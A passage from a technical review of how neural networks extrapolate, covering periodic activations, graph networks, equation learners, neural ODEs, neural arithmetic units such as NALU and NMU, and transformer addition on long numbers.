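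*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) applied the same training procedure to a wider range of signals and found that Snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate. Training often raised the frequency instead of finding the true one. At a high frequency, the wave in each unit is so small that the unit is almost a straight line, and the network can fit the data much as a ReLU network would. In the simplest test, a single Snake unit had to learn a Snake curve with a = 1, starting from a value of a between 0.7 and 1.3. The value reached 1 in only a small minority of runs.

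Frequencies are hard to learn by gradient descent. Suppose a network is fitting sin x over ten periods centred on zero, and its current guess is sin(1.17x). Changing the guess to sin(1.15x) brings the frequency closer to the correct value but raises the mean squared error from about 1.15 to about 1.20, so gradient descent moves the frequency the wrong way. Aguilar and colleagues met a similar problem when they let a network learn the frequencies of its input encoding. Training did not reliably find the right frequency, even though it was available.

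Belcak and Wattenhofer compared the methods on periodic signals scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Snake networks had a mean squared error of 0.375 with fixed frequencies and 0.391 with learned ones, compared with 0.209 for a plain sine activation. Recurrent networks, which predict each value from the few before it, reached 0.071. The best result, 0.046, came from a method that trains many small networks, each with its own candidate period, and derives new candidates from the most successful ones.

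Each of these small networks receives the remainder when x is divided by its guessed period, which maps distant inputs back into the training range, as the circle does. Searching over whole guesses avoids the misleading small steps. However, Belcak and Wattenhofer limited the search to periods between 0.5 and 1, the range from which they had drawn the true periods, which gave this method an advantage in the comparison.

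A learned frequency is also unlikely to be exact. If it is off by 0.1 per cent, the predicted wave is half a cycle out of step after 500 periods, with peaks where the troughs should be.

### Building a step of the algorithm into the wiring

Graph neural networks are the best-known case of structure in the wiring. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. If each edge has a length, one can ask for the shortest path between two nodes. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds it in rounds. In each round, it updates the distance d(u) from the starting node to every other node u:

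d(u) = the minimum, over all neighbours v of u, of d(v) + w(v, u),

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. If a node has neighbours at distances 4 and 7, with edges of length 9 and 3, its own distance is the smaller of 13 and 10.

A graph neural network also works in rounds. It keeps a few numbers for each node, passes the numbers from every neighbour through a small feed-forward network, and combines the results. Most versions add the results. If the graph network takes their minimum instead, the feed-forward network only has to learn the sum d(v) + w(v, u). This sum is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear rules.

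Xu and colleagues trained both versions on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5. They then tested the networks on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and, in the harder test, edge lengths up to 10. The networks that took the minimum extrapolated well, but those that added did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs like those in training.

Adding fails for large enough distances. Suppose two routes to a node have lengths x and y, and the same ReLU network processes each length separately. Beyond the network's last kink its output is a straight line, so the sum of the two outputs depends only on x + y. If the last kink is below 100, routes of 100 and 300 give the same sum as two routes of 200. The shortest lengths are 100 and 200, so no later layer can recover the shortest length from the sum.

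Even with the minimum, errors were high when the training graphs had very few or very many edges. The test also covers larger graphs and longer edges but not longer calculations, because Xu and colleagues chose pairs of nodes whose shortest path had at most three edges and ran the network for three rounds.

### Choosing from a menu of operations

To use the minimum, the designer must know that the algorithm contains one. Equation learners need less advance knowledge. In *Extrapolation and learning equations*, Martius and Lampert (2016) built a feed-forward network whose hidden layers contain sine, cosine, sigmoid and identity units, and units that multiply two numbers. Every trained network of this kind is a formula, and training has to find a short one.

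Martius and Lampert shorten the formula by penalising the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The penalty also makes the remaining weights too small, so for the last twentieth of training they remove it, hold the near-zero weights at zero, and let the others settle at their best values.

One approach is to train many networks with different settings and choose one that is both accurate on held-back data and simple, meaning that it has few active units. Simplicity matters because two formulas can nearly agree within the training range but diverge outside it. For example, 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 differs from cos x by only 0.0014 at x = 1, but by 4.3 at x = 4. The cosine needs fewer units, so this approach favours it.

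Tanh networks and the equation learner were trained on the equations of a pendulum with angles and speeds from −2 to 2, then tested on values from −4 to 4. Both fitted the training range to about the level of the noise. Outside it, the tanh networks quickly became inaccurate, while the equation learner stayed accurate because it had found the right formula.

Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, reported that the original rule for selecting a formula was unreliable in complicated cases. They improved the rule and added units for division. They also found that about 40 labelled points from outside the training range were enough to pick the right formula from over a hundred candidates. With these points, preferring simple formulas made the choice worse. The finding is consistent with Aguilar and colleagues' result that a few examples from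 just outside the training range can resolve ambiguities left by the training data.

The improved method also uses unlabelled inputs from the test range. At regular intervals during training, Sahoo and colleagues give the network these inputs and penalise outputs that are very large and denominators that are negative or too close to zero. The designer must therefore know roughly where the test inputs lie and how large the answers should be.

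Equation learners have also helped outside mechanics. *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) applies one to a counting problem from string theory, where the counts are so large that the networks predict their logarithms. At the far end of the test range, an ordinary network predicted 10.75 on average and the true average was 11.76, which corresponds to counts too low by a factor of about 2.7. The equation learner extrapolated significantly better.

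The candidate formulas have different functional forms, so their disagreement can be a more useful measure of uncertainty than disagreement within an ensemble of ReLU networks. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) gives an example in which the uncertainty outside the training range clearly reflects the different formulas that fit the data.

Dakhmouche and Gorji also argue for varied building blocks, but their change to the network is much smaller. They add sigmoid networks of different depths. This cut the mean squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine curve, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. The gain on the sine cannot continue far outside the training range, because each network still levels off, as their theorem shows, and so does any weighted sum of them.

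### Bilinear networks

A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them in pairs, with no separate activation function, so one unit can multiply two of its inputs exactly. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, compared bilinear networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks on tasks that repeat one learned step many times.

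In one task, 400 positions form a circle, and the network must predict the position after the current one. Nema and colleagues recorded the probabilities each network gave to every possible next position, then multiplied the resulting table by itself to predict many steps ahead. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps, and the other three for fewer than 10.

This test measures a network's confidence as much as its knowledge of the rule. If a network gives the right next position a probability of 0.99 at each step, the probability that all 80 steps are right is only 0.45. But if its most probable answer is right for all 400 positions, choosing that answer at every step gives perfect predictions for any number of steps. A ReLU network could do this too, because the positions stay within the training range and only the number of steps goes beyond it.

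The physical tests are more convincing because rounding to the nearest position cannot remove small errors in them. Nema and colleagues trained networks to predict the next orientation of a rotating object, expressed as four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. Over 200 repeated steps, the bilinear network kept this total very close to 1, while the tanh network's output fluctuated widely. The exact equation for the rotation multiplies orientation by angular velocity, which is the kind of operation a bilinear layer performs. Nema and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with algebraic structure and that the results may not carry over to other tasks.

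### Neural ordinary differential equations

An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes. In a neural ordinary differential equation, a network f supplies this rate:

dx/dt = f(x).

A standard numerical solver then computes x over time, and training adjusts f until the resulting path matches the data. The designer builds in the assumption that x changes continuously, but the law of change is learned.

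*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) introduced the method and reported that it could extrapolate spirals from noisy points. Given 30 of the 100 points on each spiral, the model had a prediction error of 0.164, compared with 0.394 for a recurrent network. With all 100 points, the errors were much closer, at 0.135 and 0.181.

Later results are mixed, even on similar problems. Several papers use the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which predator and prey numbers rise and fall in a cycle. *Augmenting Neural Differential Equations to Model Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2020) reports that a trained model followed the true solution very well from a new starting point and for longer than in training. But in *Homotopy-based training of NeuralODEs for accurate dynamics discovery* (2022), models trained on short stretches of such data fitted them closely and then diverged. In *Discretize-Optimize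 vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020), a model also fitted its training period of 1.5 time units well but extrapolated poorly.

Much of this is because the network f receives the state x, not the time. If the system keeps returning to states in the training data, f never has to extrapolate, however long the prediction runs. Martius and Lampert had already observed that predicting a time series is usually interpolation in this sense. If the training data cover only a short stretch of a cycle, they leave out some states, and there f can be as wrong as any other feed-forward network.

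*Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems* (2024) supports this explanation. It combines a neural network with known parts of a three-species Lotka–Volterra system and predicts up to 20 time units. Training on 4.5 units, about one full cycle, gave better predictions than training on 2. However, if the network receives time as an input, the later times are outside the training range. In *Learning Optical Flow Field via Neural Ordinary Differential Equation* (2025), a model that estimates motion between video frames gave unreasonable results when the solver ran past its training time.

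The original claim has therefore held up for systems that stay within states like those seen in training, but not for extrapolation in general. In arithmetic, a quantity that keeps growing soon moves outside those states. *Zero-Shot Transfer of Neural ODEs* (2024) describes the method's long-range predictions as impressive but notes that each new scenario requires retraining.

### Whether pretraining can supply the structure

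Much of this evidence is open to Rocha and colleagues' objection that such repairs work because a person built in the right structure beforehand. In another experiment, for example, Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the velocities of three bodies moving under gravity. The networks did not extrapolate to shorter distances or doubled masses. They did better once each edge carried the mass of one body times the displacement between the two, divided by the cube of their distance, which is Newton's law of gravitation apart from a constant.

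The objection is weaker when the designer leaves something to be determined from the data. In the exoplanet test, the linear fit assumed that the period was a product of powers, but the exponents were estimated from the data. They came out at 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for the star's mass, close to the correct 1.5 and −0.5. Similarly, the designer of an equation learner supplies a sine unit, but whether the formula uses it depends on the fit to the data.

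Pretraining might supply structure with even less help from a designer. The forecasting model TimesFM had an error of only 8.9 per cent without being given the period of the sine. But TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, had an error of 226.2 per cent on the same task, worse than the ordinary network. When Aguilar and colleagues gave both models sin x and cos x as extra information, without changing their weights, the errors fell to 1.0 per cent for TimesFM and 0.1 per cent for TabPFN.

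The kind of pretraining probably explains the difference. Repeating cycles are common in time series, so continuing one is a good default for a forecasting model. TabPFN does not extrapolate beyond the inputs it receives, so it needs an encoding that maps new inputs into the range of the old ones. Logarithms don't do this, and TabPFN's error on x² was still 85.4 per cent when it used them. TimesFM's error was 28.3 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the linear fit.

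Aguilar and colleagues conclude that pretraining hides the choice of structure without removing it. That seems right, but it does not settle the dispute over the remedy, because if a model learns the structure from data, a person no longer has to supply it for each problem. The evidence here shows only that TimesFM learned a useful guess. The test covered just one more period of the sine, and Dakhmouche and Gorji cite work in which simple linear or seasonal models outperformed pretrained forecasters at long range.

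## Experiments with units designed for addition and multiplication

Equation learners choose from a set of functions that includes sine waves as well as products. A narrower approach gives the network units that can only do arithmetic, and training determines which inputs they use and how they combine them. These units can multiply, so the proof that ReLU networks cannot multiply correctly for all inputs does not apply to them. They receive numbers as magnitudes, and if their weights are exactly right, their results are correct for numbers of any size, apart from rounding error. However, those weights are hard to find by training.

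### How the NALU adds and multiplies

The best-known design is the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), which Trask and colleagues proposed in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. Its first part, the neural accumulator, is a weighted sum with no additive constant and no activation function:

a = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Training does not adjust a weight w directly. It adjusts two unrestricted numbers, w′ and m′, which determine the weight:

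w = tanh(w′) · sigmoid(m′).

Every weight therefore lies between −1 and 1. Both functions are nearly flat away from zero, so large positive or negative values of w′ and m′ give weights close to −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it, and 0 ignores it.

The second part uses the same weights on the logarithms of the inputs:

m = exp(w₁ log(|x₁| + ε) + … + wₙ log(|xₙ| + ε)).

Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers, so here a weight of 1 multiplies the result by an input and a weight of −1 divides the result by it. The small constant ε prevents the unit from taking the logarithm of zero.

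A gate, g, then mixes the two results:

g = sigmoid(u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ),

y = g·a + (1 − g)·m,

where training also sets u₁ to uₙ. With g = 1 the unit adds or subtracts, and with g = 0 it multiplies or divides.

For inputs 3 and 4, each with a weight of 1, the accumulator gives 7. The logarithms of the inputs are about 1.099 and 1.386, their sum is about 2.485, and exp(2.485) is about 12. If g is 0, the NALU outputs 12.

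For −3 and 4, the second part starts from |−3| = 3, so it again gives 12 when the right answer is −12. An exponential is never negative, so no choice of weights can make this part produce a negative product.

### The original results

In their main test, Trask and colleagues gave a network 100 numbers. The network had to add up two fixed groups of them and then combine the two totals with a single operation. They reported each model's mean squared error as a percentage of an untrained network's, so 100 meant no better than untrained and 0 meant perfect.

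For multiplication outside the training range, an ordinary network scored 10.1, a network of accumulators 33.3 and the NALU 0.0. The NALU also scored 0.0 on addition and subtraction, but so did a plain linear network. On division it scored 0.7.

In a second version, the networks received the numbers one step at a time. They trained on sequences of 10 steps and were tested on sequences of 1,000, so the totals were far larger in testing. On multiplication, an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, scored 98.2 and the NALU again scored 0.0. On division, the NALU scored above 999.

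Trask and colleagues also attached the units to a network that read series of handwritten digit images. The network trained on series of 10 digits and learned only from their totals. On series of 1,000 digits, whose totals average about 4,500, the version with an accumulator was off by 57 on average, the version with a NALU by 249, and an LSTM by 8,812. The NALU did worse than the accumulator even though it contains one, which was an early sign that letting a unit select its operation makes training harder.

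### Why training often fails

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, traced many failures to the gate. Early in training, both parts of the NALU adapt to the data. The gate then moves towards one of them, apparently at random. If it closes off the correct part, that part no longer affects the output, so gradient descent can't improve it. Even after Madsen and Johansen replaced both parts with more reliable units of their own, the gated version succeeded in only 62 of 100 runs on multiplication and 37 of 100 on addition. If each gate were right half the time, a layer with ten gates would have all ten right in about one run in a thousand.

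Another fault of the gate is that it depends on the inputs. If g is 0.01 for the inputs 3 and 4, the unit multiplies them almost correctly. For −3 and −4, the weighted sum inside the sigmoid changes sign, so g becomes 0.99 and the unit adds, giving −6.81 instead of 12.

The logarithm causes problems near zero. The second part of the NALU in effect raises |x| + ε to the power w. If x is 0, ε is 0.0000001 and w is −1, the result is ten million. Such cases are common at the start of training, when networks normally have hidden values centred on zero and weights of both signs. Madsen and Johansen tested this explanation by restricting the weights to positive values, so that the logarithmic part could multiply but not divide. The number of successful multiplication runs rose from 31 to 100 out of 100.

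Finally, weights can stop short of whole numbers, because the formula tanh(w′) · sigmoid(m′) never reaches 1. With w′ and m′ both at 5, the weight is 0.993. The closer the weight gets to 1, the less each training step changes it.

If training stops with a weight at 0.999 instead of 1, the sum is too low by only 0.01 at x = 10, but by 1,000 at x = 1,000,000. A weight of 1.001 makes it too high by the same amounts. In the multiplying part the weight is an exponent, so the percentage error grows with x as well. The value of x^0.999 is about 9.98 at x = 10, which is 0.2% too low, and about 986,000 at x = 1,000,000, which is 1.4% too low.

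A network can add correctly with fractional weights. For example, two hidden units that each carry half of an input add up to the whole input. In the tests by Madsen and Johansen, networks of accumulators learned addition in all 100 runs, even though the weight furthest from a whole number was on average 0.23 away from one.

### Separate units for addition and multiplication

Madsen and Johansen dropped the gate and designed one unit for each job. Their neural addition unit (NAU) is a weighted sum like the accumulator, but training adjusts its weights directly and clips them to the interval from −1 to 1. The neural multiplication unit (NMU) clips its weights to the interval from 0 to 1 and computes the product

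z = (w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁) · (w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂) · … · (wₙxₙ + 1 − wₙ).

A weight of 1 turns a factor into x, and a weight of 0 turns it into 1, which leaves the product unchanged. For the inputs −3, 4 and 5 with weights 1, 1 and 0, the result is −3 × 4 × 1 = −12. The unit preserves the sign because it uses no logarithm. A weight of 0.999 is also less damaging here, because for large x the factor's error stays at about 0.1 per cent as x grows.

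To reach whole weights, Madsen and Johansen add a penalty to the loss. For each weight it is

min(|w|, 1 − |w|),

averaged over all the weights and multiplied by a strength λ. The penalty is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest halfway between them. Its slope is as steep at 0.999 as at 0.6, so it keeps pushing a weight towards 1 with undiminished force, and the clipping stops the weight at exactly 1.

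For the NMU, λ stays at zero for the first million training steps and rises to its full value over the next million. The delay matters because the penalty pushes each weight towards the nearest whole number, so a weight that should be 1 but is still at 0.4 when the penalty starts is pushed towards 0. Without the penalty, the NMU worked in a network with two hidden units but failed in larger ones.

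The NMU cannot divide. Madsen and Johansen left division out because no unit in their tests had learned it even once in 100 runs.

### Counting successes instead of averaging errors

The average error across training runs can hide whether a unit has learned a rule. Suppose that a unit learns multiplication perfectly in 99 of 100 runs and has a mean squared error of 10,000 in the last. The average is 100, the same as if the unit had an error of 100 in every run and never learned the rule. The median can hide failures, because it would be zero even if 49 runs had failed.

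Dividing by the error of an untrained network can also make results look better than they are. On the division task of Trask and colleagues, the NALU's score improved from 5.3 inside the training range to 0.7 outside it, but its mean squared error rose from 0.06 to 0.29. The score improved only because the untrained network's error rose much more, from 1.2 to 42. On multiplication over 1,000 steps, the NALU scored 0.0 despite a mean squared error of 47, or a typical error of about 7. Inside the training range, its mean squared error was 0.000003.

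Madsen and Johansen therefore count successes. They calculate the error that an otherwise perfect network would make outside the training range if every weight in its first layer were off by 0.00001. A trained network succeeds if its error outside that range is lower. Because a single success could be luck, they repeat the training with 100 random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the training examples.

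They applied this criterion to multiplication tasks of two sizes. With 4 inputs, the target was (x₁ + x₂) · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The NMU succeeded in 94 per cent of runs and the NALU in 26 per cent. With 100 inputs, the target was the product of two sums, each over a quarter of the inputs. The NMU succeeded in 98 per cent of runs and the NALU in none. The NMU's rise from 94 to 98 per cent is small enough to be chance, but the NALU's drop from 26 per cent to zero is too large to be.

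On the 100-input task, the NAU succeeded at both addition and subtraction in every run. A plain linear network can represent both operations exactly, yet it succeeded at addition in every run and at subtraction in only 7 per cent. ReLU networks succeeded at addition in 62 per cent of runs and never at subtraction.

The criterion is strict compared with average error, but meeting it does not show that a network has learned the operation exactly. In these tests, training inputs ranged from 1 to 2 and test inputs from 2 to 6. The least accurate weight that meets the criterion is about 0.99999 instead of 1, which makes a sum off by 10 when x is a million.

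### Improved NALU and units that divide

Several researchers tried to repair the NALU, and *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) surveys their designs. The improved NALU (iNALU) of Schlör and colleagues (2020) has separate weights for its two parts, a gate that no longer depends on the inputs, and a penalty that drives weights towards whole numbers. It restores the sign of a product by multiplying the signs of the selected inputs. If training stalls, it restarts from new random weights.

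The iNALU also caps the logarithm of its product at 20, which stops the output from exploding during training. But the product then cannot exceed exp(20), about 485 million, so even with perfect weights the unit cannot correctly multiply 30,000 by 30,000, which is 900 million.

For division, Heim and colleagues (2020) proposed the neural power unit (NPU), which uses complex numbers to take logarithms of negative inputs. In its simpler version, the Real NPU, the output for the selected inputs is

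y = exp(w₁ log|x₁| + … + wₙ log|xₙ|) · cos(π · s),

where s is the sum of the weights on the negative inputs. To divide −12 by 4, the weights are 1 and −1. The exponential gives 3 and the cosine gives −1, so the answer is −3. A separate set of weights selects the inputs by replacing the irrelevant ones with 1.

Weights in the Real NPU can also be fractions, so a weight of 0.5 gives a square root. But if a single negative input has a weight of 0.5, the cosine is zero, which makes the whole output zero. This may help explain why the unit has trouble learning from negative numbers.

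Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, improved the Real NPU by clipping its weights, penalising non-integer values, and starting the weights within a narrower range. They also extended the NMU to division with the neural multiplicative reciprocal unit (NMRU), which adds the reciprocal of each input to the list of inputs and then selects from the longer list. To divide 12 by 4, it selects 12 and ¼.

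Tests of these units used 225 training sets, with 25 random seeds for each of nine input ranges. Every example had ten inputs, and the network had to find which two to divide and in which order. The original Real NPU succeeded in about 70 per cent of runs, the modified version in 85.3 per cent and the NMRU in 91.6 per cent.

The NMRU failed in 84 per cent of runs when the ten inputs ranged from 10 to 100, with smaller leading digits more common, whereas the modified Real NPU always succeeded. Every unit failed in every run when the inputs ranged from −50 to 50 or from −100 to 100. The NMRU also tends to find needlessly complicated solutions. For example, it can select an irrelevant input together with its reciprocal, because their product is 1.

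### The units on equal terms

Results from the original papers are hard to compare because the papers used different inputs, numbers of training steps and measures of error. Mistry and colleagues therefore tested the units on one benchmark in their survey. Each unit received two numbers and had to learn a single operation on them in 50,000 steps. As before, they used nine training ranges and 25 seeds, and the success criterion allowed weight errors of up to 0.00001.

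*The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) lists the survey's success rates for each range. Their averages over the nine ranges, in per cent, are as follows.

| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 46 | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| iNALU | 100 | 88 | 66 | 36 |
| NAU | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| NMU | – | – | 94 | – |
| Real NPU | – | – | 26 | 38 |

The specialised units perform best on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no unit divides reliably. Even an observed success rate of 100 per cent leaves some uncertainty, because 25 successes in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 87 per cent.

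The Real NPU's 38 per cent on division seems to conflict with the figure of about 70 per cent on the harder task with ten inputs, but the two papers define success differently. In the division paper, a run succeeds if its mean squared error is below 0.00001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.003. The survey's criterion is at least 250 times stricter on the same ranges. The division runs also lasted twice as long. The rates of 85.3 and 91.6 per cent therefore cannot be compared with the figures in the table.

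The averages also hide large differences between ranges. The NALU learned addition in 80 per cent of runs when the inputs lay between 1 and 2, but in none when they lay between −2 and 2. A test on only one range could have made it look either fairly reliable or useless. These differences matter in a larger network, where earlier layers produce the unit's inputs and the designer can't choose their range.

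Irrelevant inputs can also make these units fail. The NAU learned addition on all nine ranges when it had two inputs, but when it had ten and only two mattered, it failed on the ranges from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1. This is probably because all the inputs in these ranges are nearly equal, so adding the wrong pair gives almost the right sum. In the other ranges, the inputs differ by up to a factor of two or include both signs. Madsen and Johansen had earlier found a similar problem with multiplication, where no unit learned their 100-input task on inputs between 1.1 and 1.2.

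### Unknown operations inside larger networks

The benchmarks train each unit on one operation at a time, and the designer usually knows which one. In a larger network, the operation may change from one example to the next. A trained NAU or NMU has fixed weights, so it always computes the same expression. The iNALU's gate is also fixed after training. This change made the unit more reliable, but it also prevents the unit from adding for some inputs and multiplying for others.

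In one experiment, Trask and colleagues used an LSTM to set the NALU's weights afresh at each step. The LSTM read short computer programs containing additions, subtractions and conditions. After training on two-digit numbers, the network still worked on three- and four-digit numbers, unlike three kinds of recurrent network without a NALU. The experiment did not test the choice between adding and multiplying, because the text of each program specified the operation and no program included multiplication.

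When a unit is part of a larger network, the other layers can also compensate for its wrong weights. Madsen and Johansen trained an image network and an NMU together to multiply handwritten digits. In some solutions, the image network output 81 for a picture of a 9, and the NMU gave this value a weight of 0.1, so the result was still 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. This works for every digit d if the image network outputs 10d − 9, so the network can answer every training example correctly with the wrong weight. Madsen and Johansen added another penalty to prevent this. After training on pairs of digits, the NMU could then multiply sequences of up to 20 digits in tests.

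The survey by Mistry and colleagues found mixed results in practical applications. Rana and colleagues (2020) added accumulators and NALUs to networks that count cells in images, and these networks generalised better to images with more cells than the training images. But they did not examine what the units had learned, so the improvement may not have come from arithmetic. Dobbels and colleagues (2020) found that a NALU could not extrapolate when predicting far-infrared radiation from shorter wavelengths. Mistry and colleagues suggest that the ordinary layers in front of the unit had mixed the inputs together before they reached it.

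More recently, Curry's domain mixed unit succeeded in all 900 runs on the survey's benchmark, which covered four operations, nine ranges and 25 seeds. Like the NALU, the unit computes one result from the inputs and another from their logarithms, and learns a gate between them. But Curry fixed the other weights beforehand, at 1 and 1 for addition and multiplication and at 1 and −1 for subtraction and division, so the unit only had to learn to choose between two operations on two given inputs.

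When training had to find these weights as well, or when Curry chained several steps together, success fell sharply. Curry attributes this to saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at its lowest. The NALU's gate had been unreliable, and here it became reliable only when nothing else had to be learned. The paper's printed formula for addition ignores the signs of the inputs and would give 7 for −3 + 4, so the code that succeeded on negative ranges presumably differs from it.

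Curry hopes to place such units inside language models, where they might replace the less reliable arithmetic that the models learn by themselves, but leaves the experiment to future work. According to *Sketchpad* (2026), other researchers have embedded non-learned arithmetic modules in language models. These modules avoid inexact weights, but the language model still has to pass them the right numbers and choose the right operation. Some of the strongest recent results on exact arithmetic, such as the correct multiplication of 1,000-digit numbers in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), do not use magnitudes.

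## Experiments with numbers written as digits

When numbers are encoded as digits, a number longer than any in the training set has the same familiar digits, but some are in positions that were always empty during training. A number of a familiar length can also be new if its combination of digits did not appear in training.

Adding new combinations of digits and adding longer numbers are separate problems. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of 10-digit numbers, so almost every pair a network has to add will be missing from its training set. The training set can still include every digit in every place, but no finite training set can do this for numbers of every length.

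### Unseen numbers of a fixed length

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can, with high probability, learn to add and multiply binary numbers exactly in the NTK regime. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible pairs. Each extra bit adds four examples but quadruples the number of pairs, so the number of examples grows logarithmically with the number of possible inputs.

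Each training example is a single step of an addition algorithm rather than a finished sum. For each binary place, the network's input holds one bit from each number, p and q, and a carry bit. Four rules apply at each place. Two write 1 in p when the bits of p and q differ, one for 0 and 1 and the other for 1 and 0. The third sets the carry if both bits are 1. The fourth moves a carry that is already set into q at the next place up, or leaves it where it is if there is no higher place. Any bit that no rule sets becomes 0.

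The network applies all the matching rules at once, and its output becomes its next input. To add 2 and 3, it starts with p = 10 and q = 11 in binary. The bits in the lowest place are 0 and 1, so it writes 1 in p. The bits in the next place are both 1, so it writes 0 in p and sets the carry. The carry followed by p is now 101, which is 5. Adding numbers with ℓ bits takes at most 2ℓ such steps.

Each training example contains only one rule, with every other place blank. In a real sum many rules apply at once, so the network has to combine rules that appeared only separately in training. To stop the rules from interfering, Back de Luca and colleagues encode the examples as orthogonal vectors. The average output of the trained network is then a weighted sum of the training answers, with positive weights for rules that match the current input and weights of zero or slightly below for the others.

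A bit that should be 1 gets a positive contribution from the matching rule, minus a little for each unmatched rule that would also set that bit. There is at most one such unmatched rule, and fewer than four cannot outweigh the matching one. The average output is therefore positive for every bit that should be 1 and zero or negative for every bit that should be 0, so rounding recovers the exact answer.

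A single trained network can still be wrong because its random starting weights shift its output away from the average across networks. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore train many networks independently, average their outputs and round the result. The number of networks needed to get every possible sum right at every step grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Rounding after each step also keeps small errors from building up.

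Multiplication works the same way. For ℓ-bit numbers, it needs 21ℓ examples and at most 4ℓ² + 3ℓ steps, so 10-bit numbers need 210 examples and at most 430 steps. The paper checks addition and multiplication by calculating the theoretical average outputs. It tests the ensemble on real networks, each with 50,000 hidden units, only for the simpler task of rearranging bits.

The theorem shows that gradient descent can learn an exact rule, but only after a person has divided the algorithm into steps and chosen an encoding that keeps those steps separate. It does not cover learning addition from problems and their answers alone. It also does not cover longer numbers, because extra bits need extra inputs, and Back de Luca and colleagues note that the network must then be retrained.

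A small network can add numbers of one fixed length exactly. An AI research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a transformer with five parameters that correctly answered all 10,010 test sums of two 10-digit numbers. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), six architectures trained in the ordinary way on finished sums learned to predict every answer digit correctly for numbers of 1 to 8 digits within 2,000 training steps. Their accuracy fell on longer numbers, even though the test supplied the correct earlier digits before each prediction.

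### Why longer numbers are harder

The first digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers. In 999 + 1, the units column adds up to 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The same then happens in the tens and hundreds columns, and the answer is 1000. If the first number is 998 instead, the answer is 999, and every digit is different. A transformer that writes its answer from left to right therefore has to compute the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

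Long chains of carries are rare in random numbers. An incoming carry affects whether a column produces its own carry only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column in ten. A network that could follow a carry through only five such columns would still get more than 99.9 per cent of random 100-digit sums right, but it would fail to add 1 to a number made of a hundred nines. High accuracy on random sums is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned an exact rule. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues measure the difficulty of a sum by its longest chain of carries. They found that including more long chains in short training sums improved accuracy on longer sums.

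The network also has to find the right digits to add. A transformer does this with attention, which weights earlier symbols by their relevance to the next one, but attention by itself ignores order. Transformers therefore usually include a position encoding, which represents where each symbol stands. In the simplest version, every position has its own learned vector, which the network adds to the digit's vector. If no training example reaches position 21, that position's vector stays untrained, like the weights on the constant digit in Marcus's experiment.

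Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a transformer with position vectors of this kind on numbers of up to 5 digits. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 6 digits. They then tried to train the later positions by adding zeros to the end of both numbers, which moves a short sum to higher places. This helped little, because the units digit in these shifted sums was always 0. On 10-digit sums, most errors were in the units digit.

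Relative position encodings depend on the distance between two symbols instead of their positions, but a distance can also be unfamiliar. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested the effect of unfamiliar distances separately by keeping the input length at 256 symbols. Their transformers learned to copy ten symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 symbols and were then tested on other delays. Accuracy fell at delays outside the trained range, although every position was familiar. Transformers with no position encoding did best, and those with RoPE, the relative encoding that most language models use, did worst. Transformers without a position encoding can still learn something about order, because each symbol can attend only to earlier ones.

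Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, found that transformers without a position encoding generalised poorly to longer sums. Addition requires the network to line up two numbers and the answer, whereas copying requires it to find one earlier symbol.

### Ways to line up the digits

The simplest way to help the network is to write the answer backwards, so that 653 + 49 gives 207 instead of 702. The network then works from the units upwards, as people do. Each new digit depends on the two digits in its own column and on the carry, which the network can infer from the previous column. In this sum, the tens column adds 5 + 4 but produces a 0, so it must have received a carry and must pass one on.

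This makes a simple method available, but the network may not learn it. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to add four numbers learned the digits of the answer in a different order from the one people use, whether or not the answer was written in reverse.

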